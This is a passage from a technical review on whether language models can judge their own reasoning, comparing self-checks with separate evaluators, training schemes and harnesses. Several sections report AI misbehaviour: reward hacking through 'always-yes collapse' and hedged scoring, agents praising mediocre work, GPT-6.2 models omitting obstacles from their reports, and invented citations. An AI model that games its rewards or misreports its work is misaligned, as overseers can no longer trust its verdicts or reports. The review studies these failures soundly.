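Lu and colleagues also compared Qwen models before and after they were trained to reason. Average problem-solving accuracy rose by 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. After training, the models accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from self-checks, but they became better at judging answers from other model families. The smaller gain from self-checks is again partly arithmetic, because a more accurate solver has less room to improve.

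Lu and colleagues suggest that this happens because reasoning models already check their work while they solve a problem. They searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong". At least one appeared in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 and 73% of those from DeepSeek, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already corrected the mistakes it can recognise, most of those left will be ones it cannot recognise, so another check by the same model would find little.

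This is plausible, but the phrases show only that a model wrote something that looks like a check, not that it found a mistake. The evidence also comes from just four families, which differ in many other ways. A more direct test would be to prevent a Qwen3 model from checking its work and measure whether a separate self-check then became more useful.

If the explanation is right, a separate self-check can add little even when the model judges well in a fresh prompt, because the model has already done much of the same judging in its trace. A judge with different knowledge could still catch the remaining errors.

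### Where checking is easier than solving

The gains also depended on the task, and were largest for mathematics, sudoku and 3SAT, a logic problem in which the solver must make each variable true or false so that every condition holds. A judge can check a proposed 3SAT solution by substituting the values into each condition.

Multiplying two four-by-four matrices has no similar shortcut, so a judge will usually repeat the calculation. Gains were also smaller on questions about science, social science and common sense, much as Song and colleagues had found for factual questions.

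Lu and colleagues found that related and unrelated judges achieved larger gains on tasks that models solved more accurately, but self-checks showed no such pattern. Higher accuracy on a task therefore doesn't by itself mean that a model can improve its results by checking its own answers.

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares self-checks with a simpler signal, the probability that a model assigns to its own answer. Self-checks often beat the average log-probability per token, but their advantage over the answer's total log-probability was considerably smaller. In one setting, self-checks were unstable across models and, for some models, across wordings of the prompt. A developer who can read token probabilities should therefore test whether a self-check adds anything to them.

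### When a model prefers its own answer

Many studies of judges ask them to choose between two answers instead of accepting or rejecting one. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to choose its own answer, which is justified if that answer is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated justified from harmful self-preference using mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks with known answers. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, since judges can favour whichever answer comes first.

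Models that solved more problems were also better judges, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 depending on the task. On MATH-500, when Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer over another and exactly one of the two was correct, its own was the correct one 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because its own answer was seldom the wrong one. The 86% figure matters more when a model is used to catch its own mistakes.

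Harmful self-preference fell when the judge reasoned before its verdict, and it was lowest in models trained to write long reasoning traces. A DTSR check saves time by requiring a number immediately, but it may lose this benefit.

Even the 86% does not prove that the model favoured its own work, because the model had already failed to solve these problems and may have been unable to judge them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge chooses the replacement just as often, authorship cannot explain the choice.

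They applied this control to four earlier sets of experiments, including those of Chen and colleagues. On average, it accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. Some self-preference remained, especially in larger models. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters showed none after the correction. In larger Qwen2.5 models, the remaining self-preference was 4.9 percentage points at 7 billion parameters, 9.2 at 14 billion and 11.9 at 32 billion.

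Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence that reasoning reduced judges' remaining partiality to their own work. Reasoning may therefore help mainly by making judges more accurate, rather than less partial. The same questions might be just as difficult for a different judge of the same ability.

Current frontier models still rank their own answers highly. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answer 620 clinical questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote them. All eight ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 positions.

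Telling the judges who wrote each answer reduced the difference by only 0.09 positions, so the preference did not depend on their being told. There was no answer key to show which judges were right, and the preference could arise without the judges recognizing who wrote the answers. A model that considers one treatment best will recommend it and then give a high rank to answers that recommend the same treatment. A self-check would still be weak evidence in that case, because the same belief would determine both the answer and the verdict.

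### A different judge or a better one

Replacing a self-check with a check by another model often changes the judge's ability as well as its relation to the solver. *PROVE* (2026) illustrates this with a method for detecting errors in answers about medical images. The AUROC was 0.821 with GPT-5.4 as the judge, compared with 0.726 when models checked their own answers. But GPT-5.4 reached 0.801 when it checked its own answers, while the other models scored between 0.642 and 0.648 on theirs. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from using GPT-5.4, although each model was worst at judging its own answers.

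A stronger judge does not always help. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in good answers and asked models to improve them, with and without feedback on what was wrong. They selected cases where only the revision with feedback fixed the error, then asked a judge to choose between the two revisions.

| Model that wrote the revisions | Correct choices by the same model | Correct choices by Gemini 3.1 Pro |
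|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 67.6% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.4% | 54.6% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was much better than Qwen3-8B at judging Qwen's revisions, but hardly better than Gemini 3 Flash at judging Flash's. The errors that Flash could not fix alone were apparently also hard for Pro, a stronger model from the same family. An unrelated model of similar ability might have done better, but the experiment did not include one.

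Another test examined whether a judge's own ability matters when another model wrote the answers. Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions and chose correctly in 87.7% of cases where it could have fixed the error without help, compared with 72.2% where it had needed feedback. Gemini 3 Flash was therefore less reliable on problems it struggled to solve, even though it hadn't written the answers.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between review by the same model in a fresh session and review by a different model. It reuses the 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 and the 150 planted errors from Song's earlier experiment, and adds GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash as reviewers. GPT-5.4 did not differ significantly from Claude in a fresh session on F1, which combines precision and recall. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, scored no higher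 than Claude.

The reviewers found partly different errors. Of the errors that either GPT-5.4 or Claude found, both found 41.2%. The overlap between separate Claude sessions was higher, at 52.2%. Together, one review by each model found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7% (p = 0.006). But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so its advantage over two Claude reviews could come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than the difference between the models.

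The results for Claude come from the same unverified records as Song's earlier study. The experiment also used planted errors, so it may underestimate how much a different reviewer would help with mistakes Claude makes on its own.

For a single check, the judge's ability at the task seems to matter more than whether it comes from another model family. Among equally capable judges, an unrelated one is safer because it is less likely to share the solver's mistakes. The case for using an unrelated judge is stronger when a system can run several checks, since different models may catch different errors.

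### Self-checks that choose among several answers

Self-checks can still be useful for reasoning models. In *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model write eight answers to each problem and choose among them. To score an answer, the model reasoned about each step separately and about the answer as a whole, and the researchers averaged the step score and the overall score. The model judged the steps from the summary it writes after its reasoning trace, and the whole answer from either that summary or the whole trace.

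| How the answer was chosen | Answers available | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No choice | 1 | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| Self-check using the summary | 8 | 66.7% | 89.2% |
| Self-check also using the trace | 8 | 73.3% | 88.0% |
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 64 | 60.0% | 88.0% |
| Qwen, 72 billion parameters | 64 | 56.7% | 85.5% |
| Perfect choice | 8 | 83.3% | 92.8% |

The self-check did better on AIME than two much larger external judges trained to score answers. These judges scored answers without reasoning first, so the self-check's advantage may come from reasoning rather than from the model judging itself. They also chose from 64 answers, which gave them more chances to overrate a wrong one. The test sets were small, and the self-check's gain on AMC was only two or three more problems solved. The comparison also lacks a simple majority vote among the eight answers, which might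 have produced some of the improvement.

The near-zero gains that Lu and colleagues found for reasoning models do not contradict this result. To pick a right answer from eight, a judge only has to score it above the wrong ones, so it can succeed even if it would accept all eight when judging each separately. A stopping judge usually has only one trace and must decide whether it is good enough, which is closer to accepting or rejecting a single answer.

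### Finished answers and unfinished traces

In all these experiments the judge sees a finished answer, whereas a stopping judge sees a trace that may be incomplete. This difference is especially important for models that check their own work, because the judge may end the trace just as the model is about to begin a check. For example, "wait" is one of the words that Lu and colleagues counted as a sign of self-checking, and it is also a cue at which DEER and DTSR decide whether to end the trace.

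The separate judge then replaces the model's own check rather than adding to it. A self-check might be more useful at this point than after a finished answer, because the trace may still contain mistakes that the model can recognise, although missing one also does more harm. DTSR gives some evidence that the replacement can work, because it ended Qwen3's traces at such cues and average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

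## Training one model both to generate and to judge

Most of the judges discussed so far had no training in judging their own reasoning. Reinforcement learning on final answers rewards a model for being right but not for knowing whether it is right. Poor self-judgement may therefore reflect a lack of training, and further training could improve it, as Tsui's fine-tuning on correction traces suggested. If so, a system might need a separate judge only during training.

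### A reward for honest self-assessment

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model both to write mathematical proofs and to grade them. A proof often has no final answer to check, so the grader has to judge the reasoning.

The researchers first trained a separate grader. They collected 17,503 contest problems that require proofs, generated candidate proofs with an earlier DeepSeek model, and had mathematicians score a sample. A rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions scored 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one scored 0. The grader learned to list a proof's faults and give a score. Its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is the grader's score and s is the mathematicians' score.

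A grader can earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while citing faults that do not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second grader to check whether the faults in the first grader's report were real and justified the score. When they made the first grader's reward also depend on this check, the average quality of its reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores remained as accurate as before. Because the second grader supplied both quality figures, the increase may partly reflect the first grader learning what the second one accepts.

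Next, they trained a proof generator with the grader's score as the reward. The generator could improve a proof when it received outside criticism. But when it had to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the grader easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues don't report how often this happened. The grader also had a separate prompt and training in grading, so the result doesn't show that the difference arose only because the generator was judging its own proof.

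Their remedy was to reward the generator for assessing itself accurately. After each proof, the generator writes an assessment in the grader's format and gives itself a score, s′. Its reward is

R = R_format × (0.76 s + 0.24 R_Z), with R_Z = (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta

Here s is the grader's score for the proof, and R_meta is the score for the quality of the self-assessment. R_format is 1 if the response has the required parts and 0 otherwise. The table gives the reward when R_format and R_meta are both 1.

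| Grader's score | Generator's score for itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

When a proof is wrong, the generator gets a higher reward for labeling it wrong than for labeling it correct, but a correct proof always gets a higher reward than a wrong one labeled accurately. The generator therefore gains nothing by writing bad proofs and labeling them wrong.

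However, the formula does not reward caution. Suppose a proof is either correct or fatally flawed, the generator puts the chance that it is correct at 60%, and R_meta is the same whatever score the generator gives itself. The expected accuracy term is then 0.6 for a self-score of 1, 0.5 for a score of 0.5, and 0.4 for a score of 0. The generator therefore does best by claiming full marks whenever it thinks the proof is more likely right than wrong. The prompt's instruction is stricter, since it allows full marks only if the generator can find no faults.

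The generator learns to judge by predicting a separate grader's score. That grader learned first from mathematicians' labels and later from automatic ones. To label a new proof automatically, the program collected many independent reports on it and used the second grader to check the faults they listed. If enough of the reports giving the lowest score held up, the proof received that score. If the second grader confirmed no faults, the proof received a 1. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

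### Repeated self-checking after training

The finished generator writes a proof, scores it and revises it until it gives itself full marks or reaches a limit of eight attempts. On 31 problems proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the average quality of its final proofs rose as the limit increased. The proofs it scored highest out of 32 were also better than average. But the final version of the grader measured these gains, so the results would not reveal errors that the grader and generator both miss.

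Human marking provides stronger evidence. For the hardest problems, the model kept a pool of 64 proofs and wrote 64 analyses of each. It then revised the best proofs, stopping after 16 rounds or once a proof passed all 64 analyses. Mathematicians judged that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with a best human score of 90.

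In this search, the same weights generated and judged the proofs, but each analysis started afresh from a finished proof. This is closer to DTSR's separate prompt than to a rating inside an unfinished trace. More checks can also make a wrong proof less likely to pass. If each check has a 90% chance of accepting a particular wrong proof, and the checks are independent, the chance that all 64 accept it is about 0.1% (0.9⁶⁴). Further checks don't help if the model cannot recognise the error at all.

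The competition results show that a trained model can judge its own proofs well enough for this search to work. It is unclear how much of that ability came from the self-assessment reward, because Shao and colleagues do not report results for a generator trained without it.

### Learning to propose a stopping point

*ESTAR* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to stopping a reasoning trace. It first trains a classifier to find safe stopping points, where a trial answer already matches the answer the model would give after its full trace, even if that answer is wrong. Like TERMINATOR, the classifier is a learned exit, but it uses token probabilities instead of hidden states. Its inputs include the confidence of the trial answer, the recent change in that confidence and how many times the leading answer has changed.

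They then taught Qwen3-8B to propose stopping points itself by fine-tuning it to write a special stop signal. To create the training data, they forced an answer after each sentence of the model's traces and inserted the signal wherever that answer matched the final one, up to five times per trace. If a trace ended in a wrong answer, they told the model the correct answer, let it continue, and marked the corrected trace in the same way.

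In the reinforcement learning stage that followed, the program forced an answer whenever the model wrote a stop signal and compared that answer with the answer key. It cut the trace at the first stop signal where the forced answer was correct. The reward gave half its weight to accuracy and a quarter each to stopping early and correct formatting.

In use there is no answer key, so the program relies on the classifier to check each stop the model proposes. It ends the trace only if the classifier's score is at least 0.9, and otherwise the reasoning continues. Training has therefore taught the model to choose when to check, but the classifier and the stopping rule remain outside the model. Wang and colleagues do not report ESTAR's accuracy when the program obeys every stop signal, so the results do not show whether the model became a reliable judge.

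The table compares the stages on two sets of medical questions, USMLE and JAMA, and two sets of mathematics problems. The baseline is a version of the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

| Method | USMLE | JAMA | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 78.1%, 2,732 tokens | 57.8%, 2,634 | 94.0%, 3,962 | 70.0%, 9,871 | 74.9%, 4,799 |
| Classifier alone | 76.8%, 549 | 56.6%, 419 | 93.2%, 2,019 | 66.7%, 3,045 | 73.3%, 1,508 |
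| Fine-tuned stop signals | 77.1%, 645 | 57.2%, 689 | 93.4%, 2,401 | 66.7%, 3,413 | 73.6%, 1,787 |
| ESTAR | 77.1%, 388 | 56.1%, 352 | 93.8%, 635 | 70.0%, 3,788 | 74.2%, 1,290 |

ESTAR shortened the average output from 4,799 tokens to 1,290, a factor of 3.7, and accuracy fell from 74.9% to 74.2%. The saving is smaller when compared with Qwen3-8B before any training, which averaged 3,727 tokens on the same four sets with 74.7% accuracy. ESTAR shortened that model's output by a factor of 2.9.

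Most of the saving came from the classifier, which cut the average to 1,508 tokens without changing the model. ESTAR reduced the average further only because of its results on MATH-500, the test set Wang and colleagues had used to create the fine-tuning traces. On the other three sets, ESTAR used more tokens than the classifier alone, averaging 1,509 compared with 1,338. It was about one percentage point more accurate on those sets, mainly because it solved one more AIME problem. The experiment is therefore good evidence for the outside classifier but only weak evidence that a model can take over the decision.

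### Training on both tasks

Chen and colleagues found that training a model to solve problems does not reliably make it a better judge. They also tried the reverse, training three Qwen2.5 models only to judge whether their own solutions were correct, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. They used an answer key to determine the reward. When judging another model's solutions, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 45.6% to 62.3%, and the largest model's rose from 64.5% to 69.5%.

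The models also solved problems about as well as models trained only on solving, and their responses were much shorter. The table averages results across six sets of mathematics problems and includes two ways of combining the tasks.

| Model size | Solving only | Judging only | Both in each step | Alternating phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2%, 1,604 tokens | 21.7%, 1,227 tokens | 21.1% | 22.7% |
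| 3 billion | 28.5%, 3,273 tokens | 29.5%, 1,936 tokens | 28.5% | 29.4% |
| 7 billion | 38.9%, 4,458 tokens | 38.4%, 1,152 tokens | 37.2% | 40.3% |

Chen and colleagues suggest that the models wrote less because they had learned when checking was worthwhile. Alternatively, perhaps training on solving made responses longer, as it did for R1-Zero, while training on judging did not. In that case, the shorter responses would not show that the models had become better at deciding when to stop.

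Alternating between solving and judging scored 0.9 to 3.1 points higher than combining them in every training step. This supports keeping the two tasks apart during training, even when one model learns both. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about models that judge images. Training the verdict and the explanation on separate examples worked better than training them together, because inaccurate verdicts made the signal for the explanation sparse and noisy.

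A model that judges its own work may also need to train on its latest outputs. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write programs and to score pairs of its own solutions, with software tests as the ground truth. The model judged better when it trained on its latest solutions than when it trained on solutions collected beforehand. Training on both tasks also raised its first-attempt accuracy on three programming benchmarks by 2.7 to 8.7 points compared with training only on writing programs.

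A version that learned to score solutions one at a time, rather than in pairs, was 6.5 to 7.3 points less accurate when choosing among 16 solutions. A stopping judge that sees only one trace could not use the advantage of pairs. Singh and colleagues did not train a separate judge for comparison.

Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Putting the Value Back in RL*, came closer to the stopping problem. They trained a small DeepSeek model both to solve problems and to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether its own solutions were correct. At test time, they increased the reasoning length until the model's probability of "Yes" passed a threshold, so harder problems received more tokens. The model's judgments therefore determined when reasoning stopped, although they were judgments of solutions rather than unfinished traces.

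### Learning to approve its own work

In all these methods, an answer key, tests or a separate grader determined whether the self-judge was right. If the reward is instead the model's own approval, the model can increase its reward just by approving more of its answers. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) call this "always-yes collapse" in *Soft-SVeRL*.

A 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere was trained to follow instructions such as length limits and forbidden words. A judge checked each response against a list of requirements, and the reward depended on how many it marked as met. The final test, IFEval, checked responses with fixed rules instead of a model.

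| Judge during training | Training steps | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 73.9% |
| The model itself, without safeguards | 400 | 55.1% |
| A frozen copy of the original model | 200 | 73.8% |
| The model itself, with safeguards | 100 | 77.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 200 | 82.4% |

A model trained with a frozen judge can raise its reward only by changing its responses, but if the same model is also the judge, an update can raise the reward by making the judge more lenient. The reward alone doesn't show which has happened. The model that judged itself without safeguards lost almost 19 points, while training with the frozen copy left the score almost unchanged because the copy was too weak a judge to improve the model. The runs differed in length, but the contrast suggests that the main danger was letting the judge change with the generator.

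Dash and colleagues added safeguards that restored an outside signal. They trained the judge on examples with known labels and on recent responses for which its repeated verdicts mostly agreed. They also penalised "Yes" verdicts on responses that had failed the overall check. Adding the recent responses raised the score from 75.6% to 76.3%, and taking eight verdicts per requirement instead of three raised it to 77.0%. Using GPT-OSS-20B as a separate judge still produced a better model, but it was also a more capable judge and its run was longer, so the difference does not measure the effect of separation alone.

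DeepSeekMath-V2 avoids this problem by rewarding the generator's self-score only when it agrees with the separate grader, so scoring itself too generously lowers the generator's reward. But an outside reference doesn't prevent every kind of gaming. Singh and colleagues found that their judge could give every solution a middling score, which limited its losses whether the solution was right or wrong, so they rewarded only scores close to the correct extreme. The generator could also produce empty programs, because the judge earned an easy reward for marking them wrong. To prevent this, they trained the judge only on pairs with at least one correct solution.

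Approval from a frozen judge can be unreliable too. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) had Qwen3-8B revise answers to hard mathematics problems after feedback from a judge. With an untrained judge, the scores rose from round to round while accuracy stagnated. As with frequent checks of a trace, each round gives the judge another chance to approve a wrong answer. If every revision were still wrong and the judge had an independent 10% chance of accepting it in each round, the judge would accept a wrong answer within 20 rounds 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰).

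Wu and Raghunathan trained a better judge by having it imitate a copy of itself that could see the reference solution. They also tried DeepSeek's method of rewarding a judge for the quality of its feedback, but with GPT-5.2 in place of DeepSeek's second grader. This had little effect, although GPT-5.2 may have been a poor match for that grader.

They then trained the generator to use feedback, either from itself or from the separately trained judge, whose weights stayed fixed. After 20 rounds of revision, accuracy was 39.4% with self-checking and 43.3% with the separate judge. This is the closest comparison between the two arrangements. However, the separate judge had also learned from reference solutions that the self-checking model never saw, so its advantage could come from that training rather than from having separate weights.

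The same study also shows how much the judge's training matters. With the original 8-billion-parameter generator, revision reached 20.6% accuracy on the easier of the two problem sets when the model checked itself without training as a judge. A trained 4-billion-parameter judge raised this to 26.4%, close to the 27.4% reached with a trained 8-billion-parameter judge.

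## Working systems with a separate evaluator, and what separation costs

Developers can also separate judging from generating without training either part, by running one model or several under different prompts. They call the program that passes work between the two parts a harness. Builders of several such systems say the separation helps, but most describe a finished system rather than a controlled experiment, so other parts of the harness may have produced some of the benefit.

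### Anthropic's generator and evaluator

In March 2026, Anthropic published *Harness design for long-running application development*, a post by Prithvi Rajasekaran about getting Claude to build web applications over several hours without human help. Earlier harnesses had two problems. First, some models wrapped up their work too soon as they approached the apparent limit of their context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. In Claude Sonnet 4.5 this tendency was so strong that the harness had to start new sessions, each with notes from the one before. The tendency was mostly gone in Claude Opus 4.5. Second, agents asked to assess their own work confidently praised it, even when a person could see that it was mediocre. This was worst in visual design, where no test gives a clear pass or fail.

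Rajasekaran split the work between a generator and an evaluator, both running on Claude, and first tried this on web pages. Both agents received the same four criteria (design quality, originality, craft and functionality), and the evaluator also received scored examples to bring its judgement closer to Rajasekaran's. The evaluator opened each page in a browser, used it, scored it and wrote a critique for the generator to act on. A run had 5 to 15 rounds and could last four hours.

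Scores generally rose and then levelled off, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. In one run, the website for a fictional museum was polished but conventional after nine rounds. In the tenth, the generator scrapped it and built a walk-through three-dimensional gallery. Stopping when the scores levelled off might have missed this version, and always returning the latest version would sometimes have returned a worse one. Pages from the first round, before any feedback, were already better than pages Claude made with no prompting about design, so part of the gain came from telling the generator what good work looks like, which doesn't require an evaluator.

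To build complete applications, Rajasekaran added a planner, which turned a short request into a full specification. The generator then built one feature at a time. Before it wrote code for a feature, it agreed with the evaluator on what would count as finished and how to test it. One of these agreements had 27 criteria. The generator checked its own work first, and then the evaluator clicked through the running application as a user would. If the work fell below the threshold on any criterion, the evaluator sent it back with a list of faults.

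The evaluator did this badly at first. It found real problems, then reasoned that they were minor and approved the work anyway. It also tested superficially and missed subtle bugs. Rajasekaran read its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote the prompt, repeating this for several rounds before the grading was reasonable. Some bugs still got through. Separation did not remove the leniency, but Rajasekaran found it far easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a generator critical of its own work. The post gives no measurements for this claim, and the experiments with fixed prompts did not test it, because it concerns how well each kind of judge responds to tuning.

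In the main example, Claude Opus 4.5 took a one-sentence request and built a program for making retro video games, once as a single agent and once with the full harness. Nextpoint's *Article Review* puts the cost at $9 for the single agent and $200 for the harness, and First AI Movers' *Harness Design Is Becoming the Real Moat in AI Agents* gives the harness run's length as six hours. The single agent's program looked finished, but the characters in the game did not respond to the controls. The harness's game worked, although Rajasekaran got stuck behind a wall too high to jump.

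This comparison cannot show how much the evaluator contributed. The harness also had a planner, which expanded the request to 16 features, and it spent more than 20 times as much money. The single agent did not have $200 to keep testing and repairing its work. The evaluator also had a browser, so it could gather evidence that was not obvious from the code alone. Browser access is a different advantage from reading the same text in a fresh prompt, and a generator that tested its own game in the same browser might also have found the broken controls.

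When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, Rajasekaran dropped the feature-by-feature stages and moved the evaluator to the end of the build. This version made a music production program in about four hours for $124. The evaluator first reported that users could not drag audio clips along the timeline, and in its second report that the recording button did not record. It could not judge how the music sounded, because Claude cannot hear. Rajasekaran concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost for work that the current model cannot do reliably alone. The newer model could do more tasks reliably alone, and for those the evaluator was unnecessary overhead.

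### Aletheia and the checking of proofs

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent that writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language. Its generator, verifier and reviser are all built from calls to a Gemini model. A solution that the verifier finds correct becomes the final output, while one that needs minor fixes goes to the reviser (Google DeepMind, 2026). The process ends when the verifier approves a solution or the number of attempts reaches a set limit.

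Feng and colleagues separated the verifier because they had observed that a model could recognise flaws it had overlooked while generating if it saw its final output without the thinking tokens and received well-chosen instructions. They suggest that training may encourage models to guess or bluff, or that a long trace may lend misleading support to a wrong solution and make it look more probable.

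These explanations have different consequences for a stopping judge. If the trace is misleading, copying it into a new prompt, as DTSR does, copies the problem too. If the model has learned in training to bluff when it gives an answer, asking it to check rather than answer might help even when it can still see the trace. Aletheia both hides the trace and changes the task, and Feng and colleagues do not establish which mechanism is responsible.

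Aletheia scored 93% on the 30 olympiad-level problems in IMO-ProofBench Advanced, as graded by human experts. The same base model scored lower through Deep Think, Gemini's system for long reasoning, at every amount of compute tested. Aletheia returned solutions to 29 of the problems and scored 96% on those. On FutureMath Basic, a set of doctoral-level exercises, it returned solutions to fewer than 60% of the problems, with an accuracy above 82% on those. Feng and colleagues could not control Aletheia's compute exactly, but it also beat Deep Think runs that used more. These results are better evidence than Anthropic's single example, but they support the whole design of verifier, reviser and prompts rather than separation alone.

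*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes an independent verification and refinement pipeline that solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with models such as GPT-5, well above what the models achieved without it. *QED* (2026) reports that a prover and a verifier produced circular reasoning when they shared a context, so its builders separated them. They also split verification into a check of the proof's structure and a later check of its details, because models that had to look for every kind of fault at once gave each too little attention.

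A second reading cannot catch every error. Without internet access, the model behind Aletheia sometimes invented references. After training with search tools, it seldom did so, but it still cited real papers for results they do not contain. In one proof, it attributed a "classical result" to a 1976 paper by Galambos that does not include it. A verifier has to look up the paper to catch this kind of error. QED compares each cited theorem with its exact published statement. InfoQ (2026) quotes the Aletheia researchers as saying that even with its verifier, the system is "still more prone to errors than human experts".

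A verifier can also be too strict. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes an agent that failed in three attempts to verify a valid proof by Aletheia. The proof relied on a convention that mathematicians would take for granted. Even after the researchers supplied the missing assumption and a sketch of a reference solution, the agent first marked a correct step as flawed because a web search had returned the same kind of series expansion in another form. It then withdrew the objection.

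### Deciding when a coding agent has finished

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally works until the model judges that it is done. Its documentation describes a command, /goal, that gives this decision to a separate model. The user writes a completion condition, such as "all tests in test/auth pass". After each turn, the program sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model, which returns a verdict and a short reason. The loop ends if this evaluator judges that the condition has been met or never can be. Otherwise, Claude starts another turn with the reason as guidance.

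According to Anthropic, the evaluator has no tools and cannot run commands or open files, so it can judge only what Claude has already shown in the conversation. The documentation therefore advises users to choose one measurable end state and say how Claude should prove it, for example by running the tests and showing the result. Users can also add a limit, such as 20 turns. The program automatically pauses the loop if Claude replies for several turns in a row without using a tool.

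In this arrangement, a model with different weights makes the decision, but the generator still controls what evidence it sees. If Claude writes that the tests pass without having run them, a careful evaluator should notice that there is no test output. It is less likely to notice a problem that never comes up in the conversation.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests, the two new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays the system card's summary that the models did about as well as their predecessor on most other alignment tests. But when a model omits an obstacle, a judge that relies on its report would lack the facts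 it needs to reject unfinished work.

OpenAI's tests did not include a separate evaluator, so we can't tell from them how many of the omissions such an evaluator would catch. That probably depends on what the evaluator receives. The full record of an agent's actions may contain the failed attempt to open the file, even if the final report does not. An evaluator that can look for the file itself does not need the record or the report.

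### The cost of sixteen checks

Suppose a model writes a trace of 8,000 tokens and a judge checks it every 500 tokens without ever stopping it. The first check covers 500 tokens, the second 1,000, and the sixteenth all 8,000. If the judge starts from an empty prompt each time, it reads

500 × (1 + 2 + … + 16) = 68,000 tokens

of trace. For a trace of length L and an interval of d tokens, the total is L(L + d) / 2d. It grows roughly with the square of the length, so a trace of 16,000 tokens would require the judge to read 264,000. Checking more often also raises the total, to 504,000 tokens for the original trace at intervals of 64.

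Most of this reading is repetition, which a KV cache can avoid. For each token it reads, a model computes numbers called keys and values in every layer and uses them to process later tokens. If the judge keeps them between checks, it has to read only the 500 tokens written since the last check, or 8,000 in all, plus the request for a rating. It cannot reuse the generator's cache for the trace, because the stored numbers depend on all the text before a token and the judge's prompt begins differently. A judge with different weights would compute different numbers even from identical text.

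An in-stream rating can use the generator's cache, so it adds only the request and the rating. Nguyen and colleagues used the in-stream version of DTSR in their audit for this reason.

The cache takes up memory. Suppose a model has 64 layers and stores 1,024 keys and 1,024 values per token in each, with two bytes for each number. Each token then takes 262,144 bytes (64 × 2,048 × 2), and a trace of 8,000 tokens takes about 2.1 gigabytes. A judge with its own growing cache needs the same amount again. On a server handling 20 traces at once, that adds up to 42 gigabytes that could have held other users' work. This memory is unused between checks, but if the server clears it to make room, the next check has to reprocess the trace from the beginning.

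The delay depends on how much faster a model reads than it writes. A model can process many tokens of existing text at once, but it has to write its own tokens one after another. The table assumes that a server reads 5,000 tokens a second and writes 50, and that each request for a rating takes 50 tokens. These figures are invented, and they leave out the time needed to write the ratings.

| Arrangement | Tokens read in 16 checks | Reading time | Extra memory at the last check |
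|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh prompt, no reuse | 68,800 | 13.8 seconds | 2.1 GB, only during the check |
| Fresh prompt with its own cache | 8,800 | 1.8 seconds | 2.1 GB, held between checks |
| In-stream rating | 800 | 0.2 seconds | Almost none |

Writing the trace would take 160 seconds, so even the slowest arrangement adds less than a tenth to the total time. This helps explain how DTSR could reread the trace at every check and still answer sooner than full reasoning. A separate judge can also read while the generator keeps writing, whereas an in-stream rating has to interrupt the trace. During a 1.6-second check, the generator writes 80 tokens, which the program can discard if the judge decides to stop.

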